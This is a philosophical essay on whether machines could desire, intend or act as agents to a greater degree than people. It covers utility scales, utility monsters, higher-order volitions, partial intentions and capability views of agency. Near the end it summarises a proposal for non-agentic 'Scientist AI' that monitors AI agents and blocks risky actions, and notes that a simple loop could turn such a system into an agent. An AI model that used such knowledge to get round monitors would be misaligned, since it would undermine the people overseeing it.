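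The number of desires a being has depends on how we count them. A woman who wants tea also wants the kettle to boil and the switch pressed to boil it. These could be three desires, or one desire and two steps towards satisfying it. A machine with a single aim might produce a million sub-goals in the same way. The philosopher John Pollock argued that it would take at least a billion billion preferences between pairs of options to hold the information in 300 desires with definite strengths. Counting preferences instead of desires could therefore multiply the number of a person's attitudes by more than a thousand trillion without changing the person. Even if we agreed on how to count, having more desires would not mean wanting anything more strongly, since a man with a long shopping list may want everything on it less than a hungry man wants bread.

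### Strength within one agent

An agent's desires vary in strength. Suppose a woman wants to go to a concert and to see a film, but can't do both. If she would choose the concert when both are equally easy to get to, her desire for the concert is stronger. This is the usual test, and it compares a desire only with the same person's other desires.

The test measures how much a desire moves someone to act, which Burdman thinks is only one of several kinds of strength. A psychiatrist might feel strongly attracted to a patient and still want, more than anything, to behave properly and keep her career. She feels the attraction more intensely, but she doesn't act on it. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, although it is doubtful that they want the cigarette more than before. Someone who wants a distant war to end may keep thinking about it all day, yet have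 no inclination to act because he thinks nothing he does would help.

Burdman distinguishes five measures of a desire's strength: how intense it feels, how highly the person values its object, how much it motivates action, how long it persists and how often it recurs. He argues that none of these has a better claim than the others to be the real measure. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, also thinks that if strength were just motivational force or felt intensity, what we want most would often be indeterminate. So anyone who says that a machine wants something a million times more than we do has to say which kind of strength they mean.

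Persistence and recurrence are the easiest to compare between beings, because they involve time, which has a ratio scale. If a boy wants a toy for an hour and a machine wants something for a million hours (about 114 years), the machine's desire lasts a million times as long. But Burdman also counts a desire as persistent when it is hard to undermine, as an athlete's desire to win can survive years of dull training, and difficulty of undermining has no obvious unit. A long-lived desire can also be weak, as when someone wants to learn Italian for 40 years but never studies it.

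### Multiplying every utility by a million

Decision theory measures more exactly how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, using numbers called utilities that come from choices between gambles. Suppose the woman ranks the concert above the film and the film above staying at home. We describe a gamble in which she either goes to the concert or stays at home, and ask what chance of the concert would make her indifferent between the gamble and the film. If she says 10 per cent, the film is a tenth of the way from staying at home to the concert. We can then give staying at home a utility of 0, the film 1 and the concert 10.

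The value of a gamble, called its expected utility, is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A 20 per cent chance of the concert and an 80 per cent chance of staying at home is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. That is more than the film's 1, so she takes the gamble. Suppose a machine has the same three options, with utilities of 0 for staying at home, 1,000,000 for the film and 10,000,000 for the concert.

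| Chance of the concert | Value of the gamble to the woman (film = 1) | Value of the gamble to the machine (film = 1,000,000) | What both of them choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 500,000 | The film |
| 10% | 1 | 1,000,000 | Either |
| 20% | 2 | 2,000,000 | The gamble |

They choose alike in every case, including cases that are not in the table. If we multiply all the utilities by a positive number a and then add any number b, the value of every gamble changes from V to a × V + b, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1. If one gamble had a higher value than another, it still does. Mathematicians call this change a positive linear transformation.

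In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, those preferences determine the utilities only up to a positive linear transformation. So the machine's numbers and the woman's represent the same preferences, just as 20 °C and 68 °F represent the same temperature. The extra zeros are no evidence of how much the machine wants to go to the concert.

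Even the claim that the woman likes the concert ten times as much as the film depends on where we put the zero. If we add 5 to each of her utilities, they become 5, 6 and 15, and the concert is only 2.5 times the film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that ratios would be meaningful if there were a special reason to set one option at zero. Perhaps there is such a reason for staying at home, if it means that nothing happens. But each agent would still have a separate scale, and we would have no reason to think one unit on the woman's scale equals one unit on the machine's.

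The result is different if only one of the numbers changes. Suppose another machine gives staying at home 0, the film 1 and the concert 10,000,000. It would give up the film for any chance of the concert better than one in ten million, whereas the woman needs a chance better than one in ten. This is a difference in what they choose, so no change of unit removes it. The step from the film to the concert is 9,999,999 times as large as the step from staying at home to the film for this machine, and 9 times as large for the woman, so the machine's preferences are more than a million times as lopsided as hers. We might call the machine obsessed with the concert, and such obsession is probably part of what people imagine when they worry about machines that want one thing above all else, but it could be obsessed because it cares very little about films.

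The same problem affects attempts to measure desire by what an agent will pay or how hard it will work. A rich man may bid more for a painting than a poor woman because money matters less to him. Likewise, a machine may work all night towards a goal because it has no desire to rest.

### Setting every agent's scale from 0 to 1

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people who rank three holidays in the same order and accept exactly the same gambles over them. For one, the holidays could range from a living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range only from bad to quite bad. We could not tell from their choices which person was which, so to compare the strength of their desires we need an assumption that doesn't come from those choices.

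We could assume that everyone's preferences have the same total range, and give each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. The woman's utilities become 0, 0.1 and 1, and so do the first machine's once we divide them by ten million. The obsessed machine's become 0, 0.0000001 and 1. No agent can then exceed another, because each agent's strongest preference is for its best outcome over its worst, and the strength of that preference is always 1.

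This rule settles the question by stipulation. If we measured climbers' progress as a fraction of the mountain each was climbing, everyone at a summit would score 1, even if the mountains differed in height. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise further problems with methods that give every agent an "equal say" on the basis of its preferences alone. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a person. Such methods also ignore emotion and the other signs we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. They give agents who could do well on their own no more weight than agents who depend on cooperation, so powerful agents may refuse to take part.

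Shulman and Bostrom also consider setting the weights by imagining what the agents would agree to if they bargained. But a strong negotiator would then count for more than a weak one, which they think comes close to "might makes right". Bargaining would also be a strange way to measure desire, since a starving man doesn't want food any less because he has nothing to trade.

### Felt intensity and other common measures

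Someone who thinks one being can desire more than another can reply that the strength of a desire depends on the agent's inner states rather than its choices. A desire might be strong because of how it feels or because of what it does inside the agent. If two agents have the same kind of inner state, one could have more of it.

On theories that tie desire to pleasure, the strength of a desire depends on how much pleasure its apparent satisfaction would bring, or how much displeasure its frustration would. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, on evolutionary grounds, that machines could have pleasures beyond the human range. An animal that stays in a fire even briefly can lose every future chance to reproduce, whereas a single meal or mating has less at stake per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer not bound by this history could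 try to build a mind whose pleasures were at least as intense as human agony. If that mind were conscious and the pleasure theory were true, its desires could be stronger than ours.

Several steps in the argument are doubtful, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves call it speculative. They also discuss whether intensity has a maximum. A feeling might reach it by taking up all of a mind's attention and overriding every other concern, and people in severe pain may already be close. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger mind that was somehow more conscious could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. It is hard to know what would count as evidence for this, or whether a greater amount of feeling would make the mind's desires any stronger.

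A measure that doesn't involve feelings would avoid these problems. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, in the sense that representing it drives a certain kind of unconscious learning. A stronger desire would drive more learning. This measure could apply to people, rats and machines, but it also needs a common unit. In many simple learning programs, each change to the program is proportional to the reward multiplied by a number called the learning rate. If an engineer makes the rewards a million times larger and the learning rate a million times smaller, the program learns exactly as before. We could instead measure the share of an agent's learning or attention that a desire takes up. But that share can't exceed 100%, and a person completely absorbed in one aim would already be close to that limit.

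Some theorists have tried to find a common unit without looking inside the agent. Luce (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, adds to the theory of gambles an operation for receiving two things together. Suppose someone values two gifts at u and v separately, and at u + v + u × v together. Gifts worth 1 and 2 are then worth 5 as a pair. If we change the unit so that the separate values are a million times larger, the pair should be worth five million, but the formula gives about two trillion. The formula therefore holds in only one unit. Luce argues that two of three possible types of people have utilities with no arbitrary unit, so comparisons between them are possible in principle. A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still ask why 1 on your scale should stand for the same strength of desire as 1 on mine.

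A more modest position is that we can compare people approximately. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a compromise between models that allow precise comparisons and models that allow none. Such a compromise fits ordinary life, where we are confident that a man whose sleeve is on fire wants water more than his neighbour wants a second biscuit, but may have no idea which of two friends likes jazz more. These judgments rely on people having similar bodies and brains and showing distress in similar ways. That evidence would be much weaker for a machine, since an engineer could make it show great distress over something trivial.

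### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974, Robert Nozick attacked utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. He imagined utility monsters, who gain "enormously greater sums of utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Suppose a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit of well-being to each villager and 1,000 units to the monster. Utilitarianism seems to require the villagers to give the monster every loaf and starve. The example assumes that a unit is the same amount of well-being for the monster as for its victims. If we instead measured everyone's well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody could be a monster of this kind.

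Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than that of the best-off human. He pointed out that a large population can produce a similar result more easily, because one population can be millions of times larger than another.

Shulman and Bostrom replace the insulting word "monster" with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. (They use "super-patient" for a being with a moral status above that of persons.) They describe several ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, some of which don't depend on strong desires. For example, a digital mind might cost much less to keep alive than a human body does. It might also run thousands or even millions of times faster than a brain, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year.

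A being could also turn resources into well-being efficiently if its preferences were easy to satisfy. An engineer could build a machine that only wanted there to be at least fourteen stars, or a red button to be pressed once. If well-being consists in getting what you want, this machine would be perfectly well off with almost no resources. But it wouldn't want anything more strongly than a person does, and it might want very little, so this efficiency isn't a sign of strong desire. Shulman and Bostrom treat superhumanly strong preferences as a separate possibility and find it "more problematic", for the reason already given about units.

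David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* seems to confuse one being that outweighs us with many beings that outweigh us together. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but its first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could copy themselves quickly and come to outnumber people. As with counting agents, a million copies would make a larger population without any one of them wanting bread more than a villager does. The villagers could go hungry either way, so the distinction may make little difference to them.

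### Desires about desires

People's desires might exceed those of simpler creatures in organisation rather than strength. Frankfurt's 1971 article introduced the second-order volitions that Arneson's grazing deer were meant to have. It begins by distinguishing wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. Wanting a drink is a first-order desire, and wanting to want a drink is a second-order one. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually produces action, so a second-order volition is a desire to have a certain will.

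Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor might want to feel their craving so that he could understand them better, without wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition to go with it. An unwilling addict does have one. He craves the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. When the craving moves him instead, his will is not the will he wants, so Frankfurt says that it is not free. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and in Frankfurt's view he is not a person, even though he may be clever at finding drugs.

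If second-order volitions turn a wanton into a person, perhaps third-order ones would turn a person into something more. The unwilling addict could ask whether he really wants to be someone who resists the craving, and then question his answer. The number of levels has no obvious limit, and counting them gives a ratio scale. A programmer could write a short loop that gives a machine a goal, a goal of having that goal, and so on for a million levels.

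But most of those levels wouldn't change what the machine does. If it approves of its goal, approves of approving, and so on to the top, it will behave exactly as it would have with two levels. A new level makes a difference only when it conflicts with a level below it. The machine would then have one more conflict to settle, which doesn't obviously make it more of an agent and might leave it unable to act. Frankfurt thought that a person can stop the series without being arbitrary, by committing herself so decisively to a desire that no question remains at any higher level. For him, then, the desire is fully hers because of this commitment, which she can make at the second level.

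The philosopher Gary Watson doubted that higher levels of desire have any special authority. A second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as more the person's own than a craving it conflicts with. Watson thought the important contrast is between what someone wants and what she judges to be worth doing. That judgment is usually about the action itself, such as whether to take the drug, so it doesn't start a series of levels. Many second-order desires also turn out to be ordinary planning in service of a first-order desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone wants to shout at a noisy drunk in the street but wants not to act on this desire, because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window.

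A machine could still do better than people at making its will match its second-order volitions. The unwilling addict often fails at this, as do people trying to give up biscuits. A machine that never failed would be freer than they are in Frankfurt's sense, but it could not do better than a complete match. This scale would not apply to the wanton, who has no second-order volitions.

### Where new desires come from

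Jebari and Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that becoming much more intelligent would not by itself make a machine want more things, although people often assume it would. Their idea of desire is broad enough that even a thermostat has one. They say that agency comes in degrees because an agent can be more or less general, and a general agent can act in many kinds of situation. A dog is fairly general, while a thermostat is hardly general at all.

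Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. AlphaZero "wants" to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches, because if it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. Combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it gives rise to a desire to eat the salad, and with other beliefs it would give rise to other desires. AlphaZero's desire only ever leads to moves on a board. Their argument can be set out like this:

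1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. The world can confirm or correct an agent's beliefs, but it can't do the same for its desires.
3. So an agent can get new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has, or through an outside influence such as a programmer.
4. A desire that an agent derives from another is never more productive than the original.
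5. So a machine with only unproductive desires will not become a general agent by learning more, however intelligent it gets.

The second step relies on a difference between beliefs and desires. If you believe that it is raining, you can look out of the window and find that you were wrong, but if you want it to rain, a blue sky doesn't show that your desire was mistaken. The fourth step relies on examples. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a particular pawn from its desire for a winning position, but not the other way around.

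Jebari and Lundborg direct this argument against Nick Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously in a system that wasn't built to be an agent. They accept that someone could build a general agent deliberately, and that natural selection turned simple organisms into general agents. But they count natural selection as an outside influence, comparable to a programmer working over billions of years.

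The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that they had overlooked an important way of acquiring desires. If an agent could get desires only from earlier desires, it would be hard to explain how it got its first one. Ngo's answer is that changing the system itself can produce desires. When engineers train a program to play the strategy game StarCraft, it starts with random settings and no desires. A second process, called an optimiser, adjusts the settings after each round in whatever direction improves the results. The program ends up with a desire to win that it didn't derive from an earlier desire. Ngo argues that the same process could produce a general agent if the training environment were complex enough.

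Jebari and Lundborg could say that the optimiser is an outside influence, which their third step allows. Ngo replies that whether it is outside depends on what we count as part of the agent. We could call the program the agent and the optimiser something that acts on it, or we could call the two together a single agent that changes itself. The machine does the same things on either description, so a theory of what it will become shouldn't depend on which we choose. Ngo's reply seems right, and it leaves Jebari and Lundborg with the narrower conclusion that a machine will not gain broader desires just by working out better ways to satisfy the ones it has. That may be true of AlphaZero, but it offers little reassurance about a machine whose makers continue to train it.

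Ngo also rejects their use of "superintelligent" for AlphaZero. Their published article cites a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but changes it to an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals. Ngo says a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent under the changed definition. He would also rather not say that thermostats have desires, though he thinks this is mostly a dispute about words.

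Human development also casts doubt on the fourth step. Schroeder suggests that a baby who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake, because her presence often comes before the things it already wants. The new desire grows out of the old ones without any reasoning about means, and it can direct the child's behaviour in many situations where the child is neither hungry nor wet. If machines can learn in a similar way, their desires could become more productive over time without anyone choosing the new ones.

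One being can desire more than another in the sense that its desires are more productive, meaning they can guide its behaviour in a wider range of situations. This doesn't require us to compare how strongly the two beings want something. We have no agreed way to count situations, so "a million times as productive" has no clear meaning yet. But a machine's desires would be more productive than a person's if they could guide it in every situation where hers could guide her, and also in some where she would have no idea what to want.

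## Whether intentions can be partial, stronger or larger

Intentions seem less likely than desires to come in amounts. Someone can want to learn the cello for years before she decides to do it and so forms an intention. People say "I want it badly" but not "I intend it badly". If an intention is either present or absent, a machine can't intend something more than a person who also intends it. But the machine could still have more intentions, or larger or firmer ones, and someone might count any of these as intending more.

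### Two evenings and one intention

In Bratman's planning theory, the woman who chose the concert over an evening at home has settled what to do tonight, and her intention resists reconsideration, so she doesn't keep reopening the question. Her intention also has to be consistent with her beliefs and her other plans. As Ferrero (2016) explains in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, Bratman thinks a rational agent is under pressure to combine her intentions into a larger one. The woman can't sensibly intend both options, because the larger intention would be to spend one evening in two places. There is no similar pressure to combine desires.

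Suppose a woman's desire to go to a concert has a strength of 6 and her desire to stay at home has a strength of 5. If she decides to go, her intention doesn't have a strength of 1, the difference between the two. She looks up the same trains as she would if the strengths had been 10 and 1. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally. They then intend only that option, even though they desire the others just as much.

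In *Degrees of Intention*, the philosopher Colin McGinn finds it puzzling whether intentions come in degrees. They result from beliefs and desires, which vary in strength, so we might expect intentions to vary too. But McGinn says they also lead to actions, which are all-or-nothing, since you either drink a whole beer or you don't. He suggests splitting the concept in two, with one kind of intention that comes in degrees and another that triggers action and is either on or off.

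Neither half of this reasoning is reliable. Something can be all-or-nothing even if its causes vary in degree. A thermostat switch, for example, is either on or off, though the temperature it responds to varies continuously. Desires also lead to actions, yet they come in degrees. The role of intentions in Bratman's theory is a better reason to think they are all-or-nothing. If the woman has only half settled what to do tonight, she can't yet plan around it.

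### Several ways to move a tree

Richard Holton challenged this picture in a 2008 paper, "Partial Belief, Partial Intention". In one example, a storm has blown a tree down across your drive. You plan to lever it away with a crowbar. If that fails, you will try cutting it up with a chainsaw, then dragging it with your car, and finally calling an expensive tree company. You can't rationally have a full intention to move the tree in each of these ways, because you know they can't all happen. But you have done more than think about them, because you have ruled out other methods and may already be preparing for several of the ones on your list.

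Holton calls an intention partial if you also have at least one alternative intention aimed at the same end. Partial intentions can conflict without making you irrational, much as you can rationally think there is a 45 per cent chance of rain and a 55 per cent chance of dry weather.

In a review with the same title as Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet replies that you have one full intention with a longer content. You intend to lever the tree away, to saw it up if levering fails, and so on down the list, and no item conflicts with another. Ginet treats simultaneous attempts similarly. Suppose a pair of doors opens in only one direction and you don't know which, so you push one door while pulling the other. You fully intend to push, to pull, and to get through by one of these means.

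Holton's example of overdue library books is harder. A man plans to return them on his way home from a seminar, but he knows he may be thinking about the discussion and cycle past the library. So he also packs his laptop to renew the books online if he forgets. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, says that a good account must explain why it is rational for him to have both plans and why it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. If he intended only to "return or renew" the books, he could leave them at work and renew them later.

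Archer thinks that a conditional intention, to renew the books if the man doesn't return them, fails too. In logic, "if he doesn't return them, he renews them" is equivalent to "he returns them or renews them", so carrying out his intention to return them would satisfy the conditional one, and he would not need the laptop. This argument seems too quick, because the man knows that he may forget, and anyone who intends to renew his books if he forgets has a reason to carry what he would need to do so.

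Archer's own solution is that the man fully intends to *try* to return the books and fully intends to *try* to renew them, and that these intentions don't conflict. Holton had objected that a man who gets home with the books still in his bag hasn't even tried to return them. Archer replies that the man may have intended to try and then forgotten, just as a footballer who has a stroke before kicking the ball still intended to kick it.

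Ferrero explains the extra luggage without appealing to trying. He imagines a traveller who intends to go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which are held at the same time, and who doesn't yet know which would be better. The traveller plans to pursue both until he finds out or has to choose, and then only one. He is committed to keeping both options open, even if that means paying for two sets of arrangements, whereas someone who doesn't care which of two cookies she gets can let either go. Ferrero also argues that partial intentions explain too little. A partial intention to use the tree company might explain why you phone them, but only the whole plan explains why you phone now, which may be because you will be busy with the chainsaw later.

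These replies seem good enough to show that Holton's examples don't require partial intentions. Even if he is right that they do, his partial intentions don't come in amounts. Your intention to use the chainsaw is partial only because you also have other plans for moving the tree, and it has no degree such as 0.3.

### Degrees with a ceiling

Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, defends the view that intentions come in amounts. In one example, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford tickets for only 19. She is confident that a strike or a closure will make her miss at least one, so she plans every visit in detail and also plans to skip at least one. She seems rational, although she can't carry out all these plans together. We could say, as Archer says of the library books, that she only intends to try to visit each cathedral. Goldstein thinks this kind of answer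 becomes less plausible as the number of plans grows.

In Goldstein's theory, someone who intends to do something is disposed to do it, to look for ways of doing it, and not to reconsider. The strength of each disposition is the proportion of relevant possible situations in which she would behave that way. The degree of her intention is a weighted sum of the three strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, and she has a full intention if the degree is high enough. He argues that a rational agent's degrees of intention obey the laws of probability.

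Suppose Susan intends each of 20 visits to degree 0.9 and the visits are independent. Her degree of intention to make all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and her degree of intention to miss at least one is about 0.88. If anything above 0.8 counts as a full intention, she fully intends each visit and also fully intends to miss at least one.

In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) is more doubtful that intentions come in degrees. He considers someone who tells her roommate, "I will probably go to the store today." She seems to have made some commitment, because the roommate could reasonably complain if the speaker then lent out the car she needed for the trip. Lennertz leaves open whether she has a partial intention or an ordinary one that she doubts she will carry out. But he notes that if she had said it was improbable that she would go, and then went, we wouldn't say that she had carried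 out a weak intention. He also thinks that ordinary commitments don't have degrees. Someone who gives up chocolate for Lent except on Fridays has made an easier commitment, but she isn't less committed to it.

Even if Goldstein is right, his scale leaves little room for machines to exceed people. If Susan's intention to visit a cathedral has a degree of 0.8, a machine's could be at most 1.25 times as strong (1 ÷ 0.8). If only a degree of 1 counts as a full intention, a machine couldn't exceed anyone who had one. Part of any gap might also reflect skill. Goldstein admits that a person can have a very strong intention to do something difficult even if she would succeed in few possible situations. A novice archer aiming at a bullseye might therefore get a lower score than a machine that never misses, but this wouldn't show that she was less set on hitting it.

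### The thousand-year plan

Intentions can grow without limit in other ways. A machine might have a million intentions at once, or a plan with a million steps, or a plan that reaches a thousand years ahead.

Like the number of desires, the number of intentions is a poor measure because it depends on how we divide them. Susan's tour could be 20 intentions or a single intention to make 20 visits. Bratman's point about combining intentions makes the problem worse, because a perfectly organised machine might have one enormous intention covering everything it planned to do. By this count, it would intend less than Susan does.

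The amount of detail in a plan isn't a good measure either. Bratman calls people's plans partial because they leave details to be filled in later, which is a different sense from Holton's. Leaving them open is usually sensible, because we learn more as the time for action gets closer. If a traveller decides in January which seat to take on a train in June, her plan becomes more detailed, but her intention to travel is no greater than before.

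The length of a plan is a more promising measure, because years have a ratio scale. Someone could still deny that an agent with a longer plan intends more. A promise to repay a million pounds is no more a promise than a promise to repay one pound. Similarly, an intention to restore a forest over a thousand years may be no more an intention than an intention to water a plant tonight. Ferrero distinguishes how settled an agent is from what she is settled on. If a person is completely settled on watering her plant, a machine can't be more settled than that on restoring the forest, although what it intends is bigger.

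The opposite case starts from Bratman's theory, in which intentions settle questions, guide planning and rule out conflicting options. The thousand-year plan does all of this on a much larger scale. It may determine which trees to plant, where to put roads and how much money to keep for the next century, whereas the intention to water the plant affects a few minutes. If having an intention just means having something that does these things, it seems arbitrary to say that doing far more of them makes no difference to how much the agent intends.

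We could try to measure this work by counting the yes-or-no questions that a plan settles. Choosing one of two evenings settles one question, and choosing one of eight settles three (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A plan that settled a million independent questions would settle a million times as much as the choice between the concert and the sofa. The scale has a true zero, which is where an agent that has ruled nothing out would be.

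However, the count depends on how finely we divide the options. Going to the concert is one option if we ignore where the woman sits, and 500 options if we count every seat. The measure also doesn't account for how important a decision is. A machine that decided in advance which way up to lay each of a million coins would get a huge score, but it would be strange to conclude that it intended a million times more than a woman who had decided to get married.

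So an agent with a thousand-year plan can intend more than a person does, in the sense that it has decided more about what it will do. That doesn't make it more settled on its plan than a person is on hers. It may well be better at planning, but that is a difference in ability, which researchers already measure by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Firmness and stubbornness

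Firmness is the best candidate for a strength that belongs to the intention itself, because two people can intend the same thing and differ in how easily they would change their minds. Lennertz suggests that when people say they "strongly intend" something, they may mean only that their intention would survive strong reasons against it. He says he would reconsider almost anything he intends to do if someone offered him a billion dollars to do something else. Firmness could then be measured by how much money it would take to make someone give up an intention. If a woman would give up a concert for $100 and a machine wouldn't give it up for less than $100 million, perhaps the machine's intention is a million times as firm. But a machine that had no use for money would seem infinitely firm by this test, even if it changed its mind easily for other reasons.

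The larger problem is that more firmness isn't always better. Firmness helps the woman ignore her comfortable sofa. But if her sister has an accident and needs her, she should at least reconsider, and if she refused to reconsider even after learning that the hall was on fire, she would be stubborn. Beyond some point, more firmness makes her worse at acting on her reasons. If firmness measured how much of an agent she was, the most complete agent would be one that would never change its plans for any reason.

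It matters which pressures the agent resists. Holton calls an intention a resolution if the agent also intends not to give it up when expected temptations arise. According to Ginet, Holton thinks it is reasonable to have a general habit of not reconsidering unless relevant new information turns up. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking already knew that she would want a cigarette after dinner, so she learns nothing new from the craving. A machine could follow this habit more reliably than people do, but the most it could do is resist every foreseen temptation and reconsider whenever it had good reason to.

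A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to reward greater firmness than this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would arrive in the morning, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. If you expect to change your mind, you probably can't form the intention tonight. A machine that could make itself unable to reconsider might be able to form it. The machine would then get the money, but it would also drink the toxin, which would gain it nothing more.

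Bratman thinks it would be irrational not to reconsider in the afternoon. Ginet distinguishes this from giving up smoking. When the smoker resolves to quit, she regards any later change of mind as a mistake she wants to prevent. But when you accept the billionaire's offer, you can already see that changing your mind tomorrow would be right. The machine can form an intention that you can't, but only because its extra firmness makes it unable to respond to a good reason.

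A more intelligent machine might also need less firmness than people do. Holton (2014) argues in *Intention as a Model for Belief* that stable, all-out states make planning manageable for creatures with limited minds. The woman can't work out her whole evening again every few minutes, so it helps her to treat the question as closed. A machine that could rethink all its plans in an instant would lose less by reopening such questions, though it would still have to be predictable enough for others to plan with it. If it planned further ahead, it would also have more to reconsider. In a thousand years the climate could change and the forest could burn down several times, so the machine should be much more willing to revise its plan than the woman is to revise her evening.

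## Agency as an ability that engineers build and measure

On the capability view, agency is a set of abilities that people can train, measure and improve. Someone who builds AI systems can ask how far ahead a system plans, how often its plans succeed, and which changes in training would improve them. She may see no need to decide whether a thousand-year plan for a forest contains more intention than a plan to water a plant. If the capability view is right, we could find out whether a machine exceeds a person in agency by testing them both.

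### What training has to add

Richard Ngo, who disputed Jebari and Lundborg's account of where desires come from, set out a version of this view in 2020. He argued that becoming more intelligent isn't enough to make a system an agent, because agency takes further abilities that a system is unlikely to get unless its training favours them. He listed six: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, judging plans by their consequences, caring about large-scale outcomes, coherence and flexibility. Each comes in degrees, and people don't have all of them to the highest degree. For example, someone who only considers doing what she has seen other people do is planning within narrow limits.

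Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to say where agency begins. They give four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world with no human in between
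- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the topic.

Directness of impact depends partly on how people use a system. Suppose a program drafts refunds for a shop and a clerk approves each one. If the manager moves the clerk to another job and lets the refunds go straight out, the program gains power and becomes more agentic on this list, though its code hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues say that their list is only for algorithmic systems and is not meant to define agency in humans. It can rank one program above another, but they don't offer it as a way to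 rank a program above a person.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed in 2025 describing each AI system by a profile with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of its goals, and generality. A self-driving car would score well on efficacy, because it is a heavy object moving through real streets, but poorly on generality. As with Dung's five dimensions, the scores don't combine into a total.

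Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability has levels. For example, a system at the lowest level of representing outcomes has only learned which things tend to occur together. Above that, it can represent what would happen if it acted, and at the top it can imagine what would have happened if it had acted differently. A thermostat doesn't represent how its actions lead to outcomes and doesn't adapt, so it lacks functional agency. An autonomous car is somewhere in the middle, and humans are at the top level of all three abilities.

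A machine could therefore reach the human level on this classification but not pass it, although it might be much better than people at the things the top level involves. Miehling and colleagues also think that a group of fairly simple agents can have more functional agency together than any member has alone, because they exchange information and correct one another. A million copies of a program might then have more agency together than a single copy has. But this would depend on how they were organised, and a badly organised million might achieve less than a good team of ten.

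### Building capable systems with less agency

If engineers build agency, they can also choose to build less of it, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they think it would be dangerous to combine it with superhuman intelligence while nobody knows how to set a machine's goals reliably. Engineers could restrict an AI agent by limiting the breadth of its knowledge, the range of actions open to it, or how far ahead it can plan, all of which are matters of degree.

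Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is a system with no agency, which they call Scientist AI. One part of it would produce theories to explain the data it has, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to cure a patient, and the system would tell her without trying to get the drug prescribed. Its answers could still change the world, since an election forecast might affect how people vote, so they suggest having the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also use it to check on AI agents, by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

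If this works, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still not be an agent. So a millionfold increase in intelligence would not necessarily increase agency at all.

A sceptic could reply that a short program would turn such a system into an agent. The program would query the system for the action most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out that action, and repeat. The combination would pursue profit with all the intelligence of the original system. Bengio and colleagues accept that other people may build agents anyway, which is one reason they want a system that can check those agents.

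The short program is also awkward for the capability view. Nearly all the ability was in the question-answering system before anyone added the loop, so if agency consists of abilities, it is odd that the system had no agency. A defender can say that acting on one's conclusions is one of the abilities, and that the others can't produce action without it. Someone who holds the categorical view would say more simply that the loop turned a non-agent into an agent.

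### Counting outcomes

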